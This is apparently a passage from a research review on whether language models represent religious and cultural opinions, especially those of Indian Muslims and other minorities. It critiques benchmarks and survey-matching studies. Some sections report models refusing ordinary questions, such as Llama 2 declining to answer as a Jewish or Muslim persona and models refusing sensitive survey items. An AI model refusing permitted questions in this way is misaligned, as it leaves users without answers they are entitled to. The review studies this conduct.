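The human answers in the study support the argument against copying local opinion better than the models' answers do. In the survey, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said it is "never" justifiable for a man to beat his wife. A model that matched people in Tajikistan would give that answer less than a quarter of the time, which is reason enough not to match local opinion on this question. It is not a reason to avoid matching local opinion on how to celebrate a wedding or care for an elderly parent, so developers do not have to make one choice between cultural variety and human rights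 for every question.

### Whose default, and whose rights?

Critics reply that a model that doesn't copy local opinion must still express something, usually whatever its developers consider normal. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026), a legal paper on generative AI, cites the philosopher Will Kymlicka's remark that the state "unavoidably promotes certain cultural identities, and thereby disadvantages others." A state has to choose an official language and public holidays, and has no neutral way to do it. A chatbot's default answers can't be neutral either, and Wingate made a similar complaint about advice that recommends therapists but never clergy. A model that avoids copying the majority's opinion can easily end up copying California's, which Indian Muslims have no more say over than they have over Hindu opinion.

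This reply shows that a liberal default needs justification, but not that it is as bad as any other default. Advising landlords to accept tenants of every faith takes a side, but it can be defended by the harm to tenants who would otherwise be turned away. Leaving religion out of advice to a grieving person is harder to defend on such grounds, because mentioning it as an option would hurt nobody. The case against copying local opinion is therefore much stronger for opinions that burden other people than for religious belief and practice in general.

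Human rights are one candidate for a standard that belongs to no single culture. Zhou and colleagues suggest building rights principles into models through Constitutional AI, a training method in which a written list of principles guides the model's behaviour, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem. One difficulty is that rights can conflict, as when a religious community's freedom to run its own affairs clashes with the equality of its members. Regional human rights documents also differ. According to Zhou and colleagues, the African charter gives more weight to collective rights, while the ASEAN and Arab documents emphasise state sovereignty and local values.

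Models also weigh rights unevenly. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to help write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right for some other purpose, such as public safety. They tested eleven models in eight languages and scored the replies from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. The right to take part in cultural life is in the first group, so a minority that wants protection for its customs would be relying on the kind of right that models more readily agree to limit.

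Most models also endorsed restrictions more in Hindi and Chinese than in English, and GPT-3.5's average was 2.82 in Spanish but 4.6 in Hindi. Samway and colleagues used machine translation, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, instructing a model to respect human rights does not determine how it will weigh them, or whether it will weigh them the same way for a user who writes in Hindi.

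Another reply is that the dispute rests on confusing reporting an opinion with endorsing it. A model can accurately report that a third of Hindus would not want a Muslim neighbour and still advise a landlord to accept a Muslim tenant. A model that could give only the advice would be useless to a journalist, or to a Muslim family deciding where to live. Survey tests blur the difference because they record the model's answer as its opinion. The objection to copying local opinion applies to a model's advice and default views, not to the information it gives about what people think.

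### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three ways for a model to deal with disagreement among people.

Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety.

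In steerable pluralism, the user names a group, a philosophy or a value, and the model answers faithfully from that standpoint.

Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a chosen population. If 30% of that population would give an answer, the model gives it 30% of the time.

The survey studies mostly test the third form, which Sorensen and colleagues recommend for simulating populations or trying out a questionnaire. They recommend the first form for advice, but a score based on a single answer letter cannot measure it.

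They also found that the usual training after the base stage worsens the match. They compared base and tuned versions of several open-weight models with people in Japan, the United States and Germany. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, the Jensen-Shannon distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan, from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States and from 0.35 to 0.51 for Germany. Tuning moved the model away from all three publics by about the same amount, rather than from Japanese opinions toward American ones. The likely reason is that tuning concentrates the model's responses on a single answer, as Santurkar and colleagues saw in OpenAI's tuned model.

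### One question under each form

Suppose a Muslim in an Indian city asks a chatbot whether people should accept a family of another faith as neighbours.

If the model matches the national spread of opinion, most replies will welcome the family but some will not. Hindus make up 81.7% of Pew's weighted sample and 36% of them would refuse a Muslim neighbour, so Hindus alone would account for refusals in

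0.817 × 0.36 = 0.29,

or 29% of replies about Muslim neighbours. A user who asked ten times would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one refusal (1 − 0.71¹⁰). Sorensen and colleagues list this as a limitation of the form, since a common opinion appears often even if it is harmful. The developer also has to choose the population. A model matched to Indian Muslims would presumably refuse a Muslim family far less often, but nothing in the definition says which population is the right one.

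A model can also match national opinion while completely misrepresenting the groups within the country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two groups of equal size, with 80% support for something in one and 20% in the other. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50% exactly. In another example, people divide 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers, and a model gives 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only a tenth of the probability, but it leaves out the answer that one person in ten chose.

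Under steerable pluralism, the user chooses whose view to hear. She could ask for a Muslim's answer, or ask how her Jain neighbours might feel. In Pew's survey, 54% of Jains said they would refuse a Muslim neighbour. If a model always gave the most common Jain answer, it would say every time that a Jain would refuse, and the user would never learn that nearly half of the Jains surveyed did not say this.

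Wu and Bodhwani propose a measure that exposes this kind of exaggeration. It is the default model's distance from the group minus the steered model's distance. Suppose the default model refuses 5% of the time, compared with 54% of Jains. On a yes-or-no question, the distance can be the difference in percentages, so the default model is 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49 from the Jains. A steered model that always refuses is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 from them. The instruction has reversed the model's answer but brought it only 0.03 closer to the Jains.

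People who want to justify excluding her can also steer a model. A landlord could ask for the view of someone who wants only Hindu tenants and receive a polished argument. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may have to refuse some requests of this kind, so somebody must decide which views are off limits.

Under Overton pluralism, the model would give the user a single reply with several positions. Some people would accept neighbours of any faith, some would accept only certain faiths, and some prefer to live among their own community. The model would explain the reasons for these positions and could include how common each one is, so she would not get one group's answer by chance. But by the definition above, a view that 36% of Hindus hold probably counts as reasonable, because much of the population agrees with it. The model would then present her exclusion as one reasonable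 option among several. The developer could rule it out as discriminatory, but that again relies on the developer's values.

All three forms require a developer to judge which opinions are acceptable. The first makes that judgement easiest to see, since a reader can check which views the reply includes. It seems best for a question like this one, provided that the reply reports that some people oppose having Muslim neighbours without recommending that view.

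### How many views do models show?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well models' replies cover the range of views on a question. In the study, 1,208 Americans wrote their views on 60 contested questions, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave a reply an average of at least 4 out of 5. On average, the models covered 39% of the views on a question. The best replies from all eight models together would have covered 69%.

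On the 15 questions that an earlier study of political slant had also used, models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted to readers. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was moderate (−0.41), but with only seven models it could easily be chance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) raises the related concern that adding one group's view to a reply may make another group like it less, and that a long reply is harder to read. For example, the Muslim user might reasonably dislike a reply that explains why some people don't want her as a neighbor.

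None of the studies that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed includes a comparable test for religious minorities in Asia. They found 29 papers, up to October 2026, that tied a form of pluralism to a defined human population. Only four tested whether models show a range of views, and none of the four did so for particular countries or subgroups.

### WorldView-Bench

In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025) tried to measure and widen the range of cultural perspectives in models' written answers. Their benchmark has 175 open-ended questions, such as "Is it possible for science and religion to coexist harmoniously?", with 25 in each of seven categories. They tested eight models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and the Qatari model Fanar.

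GPT-4o read each answer and sorted its references into eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and "Others". If pᵢ is the share of references in class i, the score is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 8,

which is 0 when every reference belongs to one class and 1 when all eight have equal shares.

The average score was 0.13. Mushtaq and colleagues describe this as "13% culturally inclusive", but the scale doesn't work like a percentage. A split of 92% to 8% between two classes gives 0.13, and an even split gives 0.33. Apart from the class "Others", Western references dominated, even for Fanar. "Others" also includes references unrelated to culture, so a plain practical answer lowers the score as much as a one-sided cultural one.

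They then tried two remedies. The first, a prompt telling models to consider many traditions, doubled the average score to 0.26, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.56. In the second, several copies of GPT-4o each answered on behalf of one culture, and another copy combined their answers. The combined answers scored 0.94.

The 0.94 shows only that the references were spread evenly across the cultures. The system had a separate agent for each culture being scored, with instructions to draw on that culture. The Islamic agent, for example, had instructions to refer to the Quran, the Hadith and scholars like Al-Ghazali in ethical discussions. GPT-4o both wrote the references and counted them, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Nobody from any of these cultures judged whether the answers represented their views.

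The questions have a similar weakness. OpenAI's o1 model wrote them, another model checked them, and two human experts made the final decisions. For the automatic check, Mushtaq and colleagues used ideas from Socrates, Habermas, Gadamer, Foucault and Rawls, all Western philosophers, so the questions may suit a Western seminar better than a dispute in Lucknow or Jakarta.

The classes are also too broad to represent minorities within a country. The benchmark describes the South Asian perspective through the Bhagavad Gita, the ancient adviser Chanakya and the poet Tagore. An Indian Muslim would fall under "Islamic", together with Moroccans and Indonesians, while Sikhs and Jains have no obvious place. On the question about neighbours, a reply could get a nearly perfect score by referring to all seven named cultures, without mentioning that Indian Muslims and Hindus might see the matter differently.

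## Are religious minorities represented worse than majorities?

A language model could misrepresent Indian Muslims in several ways. It might attribute opinions to them that few of them hold, associate Muslims with crime or extremism, or write about Indian life as if there were no Muslims in it. A model could do any one of these without the others, and researchers test for them in different ways, often on different models. Evidence that a model stereotypes Muslims is therefore not evidence that it gets their opinions wrong or leaves them out.

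### Scores on religious questions

In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar and colleagues tested five models on Pew's three surveys of Asia, which cover 12 countries and territories. Three models were open-weight (Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B) and two were proprietary (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They asked every question in English and in one to three local languages. Pew publishes these questionnaires only in English, so the researchers hired translators, about 70% of them native speakers.

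Shankar and colleagues conclude that models fail to represent religious views accurately, "especially those of minority groups". Their main evidence about religious views is that models get lower representativeness scores on religious questions than on non-religious ones. GPT-4o-mini's score dropped from 95.2% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 94.6% to 89.9%, which roughly doubles their distance from a perfect score. The breakdown by topic makes this evidence less convincing.

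| Topic of the question | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious topics | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| Demographics, such as age or education | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

According to the paper, religion has the lowest scores, but GPT-4o-mini scored lower on demographics and Gemini scored slightly lower on "other" non-religious topics. The figures for all non-religious questions are identical to those for government and politics alone. This is only possible if the demographics and "other" groups contain hardly any questions, because their lower scores would otherwise reduce the average. The five-point drop for religion may instead be relative to each model's best topic. Relative to their scores on "other" topics, GPT-4o-mini scored 2.6 points lower on religion and Gemini scored 0.4 points higher.

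The questions were also sorted crudely. A question counted as religious only if it contained the word "religion" or "religious", so one about karma or a Muslim neighbour could be put in another group.

The paper's other measures show almost no difference. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The other is the Hellinger distance,

H = √(1 − Σ √(p × q)),

where p and q are the probabilities that people and the model give to each option. It also runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. On religious questions, GPT-4o-mini's divergence was 0.004 lower and its Hellinger distance 0.008 higher. Gemini's figures were both lower, by 0.018 and 0.019, so by these measures it did slightly better on religion.

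The number of answer options might explain the disagreement. The representativeness score divides the error by the number of steps on the scale, so misplacing 10% of the probability by one step lowers the score by 3.3 points on a four-option question and 10 points on a yes-or-no question. The other two measures don't depend on the length of the scale. If more of the religious questions were yes-or-no, the score would drop even if the models were no worse at them.

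### What the open-weight figures cover

For the open-weight models, Shankar and colleagues give detailed figures for one place each.

| Model and place | Representativeness | Divergence, English | Divergence, local language | Hellinger distance, English | Hellinger distance, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Sri Lanka (Sinhala) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Taiwan (Chinese) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
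| Mistral 7B, South Korea (Korean) | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The caption to the paper's chart of the divergences confirms that they cover religious questions, while the representativeness scores cover non-religious ones.

The paper compares these models' performance on religious and other questions using different measures, with divergence for the religious questions and a representativeness score for the rest.

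A rough conversion is possible. The divergence can never exceed the share of probability that has to move, and whatever moves must travel at least one step. So on questions with four options,

R ≤ 1 − JSD / 3.

With fewer options, the limit is lower still. A divergence of 0.47 limits Gemma's score on religion to about 0.84, and 0.88 limits Llama's to about 0.71. If the religious questions mostly had four options or fewer, the drop was at least 12 points for Gemma and 24 for Llama, much larger than for the proprietary models. (The paper sometimes calls these values "distances", which would weaken the conclusion. But the Jensen-Shannon distance is never smaller than the Hellinger distance, and the local-language values for Gemma and Llama are, so they must be divergences.)

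The high scores on non-religious questions are harder to believe than the low ones on religion. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used the same score on World Values Survey questions in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored between 59% and 65% without demographic instructions. They asked different questions and had the models write their answers, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, 95% in Taiwan would be surprising for a model with 1 billion parameters. If that score is too high, the estimated drop is too large as well.

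These figures are decent evidence that small open-weight models can get public opinion on religion badly wrong. But they don't measure how well the models represent minorities, because Shankar and colleagues compared each model with a country's public as a whole.

### Do local languages help?

All three open-weight models had lower divergence on religion when the prompt was in the local language. The largest drop was almost a third, for Gemma in Sri Lanka. Shankar and colleagues call the improvement consistent in their results section, but they write in their discussion that the gaps persist in local languages and "in some cases get amplified".

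We can't tell from the table which is right. It has three of the 48 possible comparisons, since the study tested three open-weight models on 16 pairings of a place with a local language. Each of the three involves a different model in a different place, so we also can't tell whether Gemma improved most because of the model, the language or the country.

The Hellinger distances did not change in two of the three cases and barely changed in the third. The divergence can change when the average Hellinger distance does not, because on any single question the divergence is between 1 and 1.44 times the square of the Hellinger distance, and squaring gives large errors more weight. Suppose a model has Hellinger distances of 0.9 and 0.1 on two questions in English, and 0.5 on both in Sinhala. The average distance is 0.5 in both languages, but the average square falls from 0.41 in English to 0.25 in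 Sinhala. Switching to Sinhala would have improved the model's worst answer and made its best answer worse. Something like this may have happened with Gemma, in which case a Sri Lankan user would find it better in the local language on some religious questions and worse on others.

Shankar and colleagues asked whether using local languages reduces or worsens bias towards particular groups within a country. Sri Lanka would be a good place to test this, since most of its Hindus and Muslims speak Tamil and most of its Buddhists speak Sinhala. The researchers prompted the models in both languages, but they gave a detailed result only for Sinhala, which they compared with the whole population.

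### Which descriptions of a group seem plausible

The paper's claim about minorities rests mainly on a different test, which Shankar and colleagues ran only on the two proprietary models. They gave the models pairs of positive and negative scenarios about Indian religious groups and asked which was more plausible. They used the choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Each group had one rating for negative scenarios and one for positive, and the difference measured how far the model leaned towards negative descriptions of that group.

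GPT-4o-mini favoured negative descriptions of Shias (+28.9), Sunnis (+23.3), Jains (+16.8) and Parsis (+16.5), with smaller differences for Buddhists and Baha'is (about +4 each). It favoured positive descriptions of Hindus (−13.0), Sufis (−10.1), Sikhs (−9.3) and Christians (−5.0), and was nearly neutral about Bohra Muslims (−1.2). The paper reports broadly similar results for Gemini, including a negative lean for Sunnis.

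The results only partly support the idea that models favour the majority. Hindus, the majority, had the best results, but Sikhs, a small minority, did nearly as well. Shias and Sunnis had the worst results of any group, while Sufis, who follow a mystical tradition within Islam, had the second best. Pew found that some Hindus and Sikhs also identify with Sufism, which may partly explain the Sufi result. Any conclusion about how the model treats "Muslims" depends on which word the prompt uses for them.

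The differences are also small if the ratings use the usual chess scale. A gap of 28.9 points would mean that, against an average group, the model chose Shias about 52% of the time in negative scenarios and 48% in positive ones. A difference of that size could matter in a system making millions of decisions, but few users would notice it.

Two of the paper's other tests suggest that GPT-4o-mini is not especially bad on religion. On Korean questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, its accuracy was 62.5% for religion and 61.1% overall. Given 105 pairs of sentences about religion, it picked the less stereotyped sentence about 92% of the time. Gemini did so 68% of the time, picked the more stereotyped sentence 16% of the time, and otherwise gave unusable answers. However, the prompt asked for the "more socially acceptable" sentence, and a model could pick the acceptable sentence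 here but still repeat the stereotype elsewhere.

### Stereotypes of Indian groups in open-weight models

In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on open-weight models. They tested 14 models, ten of them open-weight versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Their benchmark, INDIC-BIAS, covers 85 Indian identities, 12 of them religious and the rest based on caste, region or tribe. Twenty-two annotators from different parts of India collected about 20 stereotypes for each identity, and five sociologists reviewed them. GPT-4o helped write the benchmark's scenarios, and people checked about 20,000 of them.

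In one task, the model reads two sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as a Hindu or a Muslim man caught picking a tourist's pocket, and chooses the more plausible one. In another, it reads an ambiguous story about members of two groups and decides who probably deserves the blame or the credit. Nawale and colleagues then ranked the groups by how often the models chose them and calculated

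rank shift = rank in negative scenarios − rank in positive scenarios.

A group that came second in negative scenarios and ninth in positive ones would score −7, a strong negative bias.

The abstract reports strong bias against marginalised groups, and the caste results clearly support this. In plausibility scenarios about crime, the models chose Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable, in nearly 70% of the comparisons involving them, and chose Brahmins in fewer than 35%. For religion, however, the bias in the task about blame and credit was, on average, negative for the major religions and sects and positive for smaller groups such as Buddhists, Jains and Sufis. This is evidence against a general rule that models treat smaller religious communities worse. It does not rule out bias against Muslims, who are a minority in India but belong to one of its major religions.

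The favourable result for Jains contradicts the one in *Mind the Gap*, although the tests seem closely related. Shankar and colleagues call their test IndiBias, the name of an older benchmark, but all 11 of their groups are on Nawale and colleagues' list of 12, and the plausibility format is the same. One result is for GPT-4o-mini judging plausibility, while the other is an average of 14 models assigning blame and credit. For a small community, the direction of the bias may depend on the model and the task. Rank shifts also don't show the size of an effect, since a few answers can reorder groups with almost equal ratings.

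Nawale and colleagues also measured how often models linked a group with a stereotype from their list. The table shows the results for religion. In the writing task, the model wrote a report or story about two groups and two stereotypes, without being told which stereotype went with which group.

| Model | Chose the stereotyped group as more plausible | Declined to choose one | Made the stereotyped link in writing |
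|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 0% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 24% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 27% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 35% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 65% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 73% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 67% |

A model that never declines and guesses at random would choose the stereotyped group half the time. Llama 3.2 1B did this, so its 49% is not a sign of a stereotype, while Mistral Small's 73% clearly is. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o have low figures largely because they usually declined to choose. In the writing task, the largest Llama and Gemma models made the stereotyped link about four times out of five, more often than any of the proprietary models. They have probably learned the stereotypes better than small models, and the task gave them no obvious point at which to refuse. Llama 3.3 70B also rated the writing, including its own, but its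 ratings matched those of human judges about 93% of the time in a check of 250 texts.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the three harms in open-weight models. But the percentages are averages over all religious identities, including the Hindu majority, whose listed stereotypes include being ritualistic and intolerant of other religions. The averages show that the models stereotype religious groups, but not whether they stereotype minorities more than the majority.

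Other researchers have reached different conclusions about whether models are more biased on religion than on other subjects. *IndiCASA* (2025), another test of Indian stereotypes, found less bias on religion than on most other subjects. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, for example, scored 12.3 for religion and 17.1 for caste, where a higher score means more bias. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) found a larger imbalance for religion than for race or gender in every combination of model and language. Sun used 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, and the three open-weight models scored worse than the three proprietary ones throughout. The two tests use different material and scoring methods. Some of the smallest models in *IndiCASA* also skipped many items, so its low scores may be less reliable. Neither result compares a majority religion with a minority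 one.

### Refusals and stock emotions

*Divine LLaMAs*, an older study by Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), compared religions directly. It asked seven models to take on a persona, such as a devout Hindu or a cultural Catholic, and name the emotion that person would feel in a given situation. The situations were 7,586 real events from an international survey, such as a grandmother's death or a betrayal by friends. Using 19 personas and three wordings of the instruction, the study collected about 3 million answers.

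Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters refused to answer as a Jew 56% of the time and as a Muslim 32% of the time, but refused to answer as a Catholic, Hindu or Protestant only 6% to 9% of the time. Its developers may have trained it to be so careful about antisemitism and Islamophobia that it treated an ordinary question about a Jewish person's feelings as a risk. Later models refused less often. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters refused to answer as a Jew or Muslim about 7% to 8% of the time, the 70-billion version almost never refused, and Mistral 7B's refusal rates were negligible.

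The answers were often stereotyped. Every model tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did so in 55% of its answers for a cultural Buddhist. The same model chose shame in 42% of its answers for a devout Jew, compared with 11% for a devout Catholic. For Hindus, the Llama 2 models often answered "ahimsa", the principle of non-violence, which is not an emotion, while the Llama 3 models mostly answered "krodha", or wrath. Hindus had hardly changed between the two releases, so neither answer is likely to reflect what they feel.

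Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not survey believers, and they acknowledge that stereotypes are hard to separate from what a religion teaches its followers to feel. Compassion, for example, is central to Buddhism. But the events range from bereavement to good news, so a single emotion in more than half the answers is too uniform.

"Divine LLaMAs" found that language models portray the major religions of the United States and Europe with the most nuance, and strongly stereotype Hinduism and Buddhism. Whether a religion is a minority depends on where it is counted. Hindus are about four-fifths of India's population, but they are probably a much smaller presence in English text from the internet. A model could therefore give too much space to Hindus in stories about India while describing them in a shallow way.

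### Absence from stories

The main evidence that models leave minorities out comes from Seth and colleagues, who collected 7,200 GPT-4 Turbo stories about Indian births, weddings and deaths. Muslims hardly appeared in the stories, even when the prompt asked for variety. The researchers counted a story as Hindu if it mentioned things like Vedic chants or food offered at a temple, and as Muslim if it mentioned a mosque or an Islamic ritual. They generally excluded the roughly 8% of stories they could not assign to a religion.

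Seth and colleagues argue that a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the near-absence of Indian Muslims, because Wikipedia and other common training sources contain plenty of text about them. They also left the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, at 1. This value leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so the narrow range of stories was not caused by reduced randomness.

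The study covers one proprietary model, prompted in English. Seth and colleagues expect similar results from other models because developers train them on similar text. That expectation is reasonable but untested. The nearest evidence for open-weight models is Llama 2's high refusal rate, a problem that newer models mostly do not have. Wingate and colleagues tested 27 models, some of them open-weight, and found that they rarely mentioned religion in everyday advice, but that omission affects believers in majority and minority religions alike.

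Repeating the experiment on open-weight models would be fairly easy, since the half on religion needs only 3,600 stories. It would also be more informative, because researchers could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version and find out whether the Muslim characters disappear in the original training or later.

### Comparing the groups' fit directly

To test whether a model represents a minority's opinions worse than the majority's, researchers need to compare its answers with each group's answers to the same questions. Wightman and colleagues did this in Europe, using models including the open-weight DeepSeek V3. They found a poor fit for both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Because Orthodox Christians are the majority in countries such as Bulgaria and Greece, minority status alone may not explain the poor fit. The gaps may be larger than reported, because the researchers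 excluded eight questions that some models would not answer, many of them on controversial topics.

*Mind the Gap* does not compare how well models represent religious minorities and majorities in Asia, although Pew recorded every respondent's religion. In 2025 the same team measured Llama 3.2's distance from each religious group in India, but did not use the distances to determine which group the model represented worst. That study's profiles of the respondents closest to the model cannot be used to determine this either, because they depend too much on the make-up of the sample.

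Even in a direct comparison, a lower score for a minority would not by itself show that a model is hostile to it. In a Pew survey, 67% of Hindus and 80% of Muslims said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying outside their religion. Suppose a model gives "very important" a probability of 20% in both cases. If the other answers count as a single option, its representativeness score is 0.53 for Hindus and 0.40 for Muslims. The score for Muslims is lower only because the model's answers are more liberal than those of either group, and Muslims' answers are further from the model's on this question. A critic who worries about a Western outlook would object to both scores, though someone who thinks models should not copy local opinion might not.

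A useful benchmark would be how closely Hindus' and Muslims' answers match. On the marriage questions, Hindus' answers would score 0.87 as a description of Muslims' answers. If, across many questions, a model described Muslim opinion less accurately than Hindus' answers do, Muslims would have good reason to say that it doesn't represent them. Pew interviewed enough Indian Muslims for this comparison, but so few Jains that only a very large gap could be detected for them.

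## Can prompts, local languages or regional training bring out local views?

A model's answers may differ from those of Egyptians or Indians because it has learned too little about their opinions, or because it has learned enough and still answers differently. A better prompt can bring out opinions the model has already learned, but it needs more training to learn the missing ones. Researchers have looked for unexpressed opinions in models' probabilities and tried to draw out local views with prompts, translations and extra training.

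### Answers behind a refusal

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, most of them open-weight, on 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. They compared the results with 1.53 million survey responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They singled out 29 questions on subjects that developers often train models to handle cautiously, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and tolerance of other religions. Instruction-tuned models refused to answer these 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for harmless questions, such as how important family is.

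A model that writes "I cannot answer this" still gives some probability to each answer option. The researchers recorded those probabilities at the point where the refusal began, rescaled them to add up to 1, and worked out the average answer they implied. They scored it by

fit = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option),

which is 1 for a perfect match. On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 3 scores 0.97 if the survey average is 2.9.

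On the 29 sensitive questions, the probabilities behind refused answers matched the survey results better than the answers that models gave freely. Their fit was higher (0.718 against 0.690) and their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the survey was lower (0.259 against 0.320).

Zahraei and colleagues call this pattern suppression, meaning that the model's probabilities are fairly close to public opinion but its safety training stops it from answering. They contrast it with misrepresentation, where the model answers readily but its answer is far from public opinion. They classed 11 of the 29 questions as suppression and nine as misrepresentation, and found no serious problem with the other nine. In their view, a different prompt can partly overcome suppression, while misrepresentation calls for different training data.

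Results from the OLMo 3 models, whose developers publish a version from each stage of training, support this account. The 32-billion-parameter model refused 9% of sensitive questions after the first stage of instruction training and 36% after the last. The fit of the answers it still gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67, so the extra training does not seem to have erased what the model had learned. Zahraei and colleagues also managed to change whether some models refused, which suggests that refusing is partly separate from what a model has learned about public opinion.

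### How local are the hidden answers?

The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, less than a tenth of a step on a four-point scale. It also depends on the choice of questions. When three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, the top quarter came to 222 questions, including the original 29. On this wider set the average gap was zero, although the divergence still slightly favoured the refused answers. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that suppression affects only the few subjects that safety training targets. That is plausible, but because the average gap disappeared on the wider set, the result needs repeating on new questions about the same subjects.

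Results for single questions are unreliable. In a check on one model, Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters, reversing the option labels changed the fit by an average of 0.147 per question, and replacing numbers with letters changed it by 0.099. Zahraei and colleagues therefore rely only on averages, arguing that the errors go in both directions. But the errors did not cancel out in this check. Reversing the labels raised the average fit by 0.070, more than twice the gap behind the theory. The gap would remain if the labels affected refused and freely given answers equally, so the comparison should be repeated with the labels reversed.

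Three people read 500 of the responses counted as refusals and found that 27% contained an answer, often after a disclaimer such as "I don't have survey data." These misclassifications do not explain the result, because the gap grew slightly when the researchers removed the doubtful cases.

Another possibility is that a model close to refusing spreads its probability more evenly over the options, which would move its average answer towards the middle of the scale, where many national averages also lie. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar effect in American surveys, where models that spread their answers almost evenly seemed to represent the most divided groups. The lack of a clear gap on less sensitive questions counts against this explanation, but comparing the model's answers with evenly spread ones would test it directly.

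The most serious limit is that the probabilities behind a refusal contain little about the specific country in the prompt. When a model refuses a question about Egyptians, for example, its probabilities may resemble only the opinion of the wider region. Zahraei and colleagues checked whether these probabilities favoured the majority answer of the country in the prompt over the majority answers of other countries. For most models the difference was zero or slightly positive.

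The line between suppression and misrepresentation is also less clear than it sounds. Models' answers had the same average fit (0.58) for questions about homosexuality and gender equality, yet the paper calls the former "reasonably accurate" and the latter badly answered. The difference is in refusals, which were almost twice as common for the questions about homosexuality. On the six questions about religious tolerance, models refused 21% of the time and had a fit of 0.67 when they answered. Only two of the six counted as suppression, so refusals can explain only part of the poor fit on religion.

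### Reporting an opinion instead of adopting it

The wording of the prompt affects both how often models refuse and how well their answers fit. Zahraei and colleagues asked some questions in the form "Imagine you are Tunisian" and others in the form "How would an average Tunisian respond?" On sensitive questions, the models refused 24.1% of the time when told to imagine being the person and 17.6% of the time when asked about the average person. Compared with a prompt that named no nationality, asking about the average person raised the fit by 0.081, while telling the model to imagine being that person raised it by 0.031.

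Tunisians' average answer on how much they trust people of another religion is 2.9, on a scale from 1 (completely) to 4 (not at all). GPT-4o mini refused to answer as a Tunisian, but answered 3 when asked about an average Tunisian. A developer who does not want a model to express distrust of other faiths may be happy for it to report that many people feel it.

This wording brought the models' answers closer to the national average but made them more uniform, and their divergence from the real spread of opinion rose from 0.435 to 0.451. Asking about the average citizen of a country also encourages models to give the majority's answer, which is little help to a member of a minority.

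Larger and newer models respond much more strongly to the name of a country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models, one each from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8) and the Chinese company Alibaba, to estimate, for 40 countries, what percentage of people would choose each answer to the ten questions behind the cultural map. On the version of the map they used, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Naming the country reduced this to 0.15 to 0.24 units.

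So current models contain a lot of information about national values, even if their default answers don't reflect it. That information is least accurate for much of the region that Pew surveyed. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries and territories that the models placed least accurately. The average error was 0.40 units for Thailand, compared with 0.09 for Iran.

These results are for whole countries, and a model could describe Indians well on average while misdescribing Indian Muslims. Shankar and colleagues tried to steer Llama 3.2 by religion and its answers hardly changed, but they used a very small model and told it to answer as a believer. Asking a current model what percentage of Indian Muslims would choose each answer would be a better test of what it has learned about them.

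### Does the local language help?

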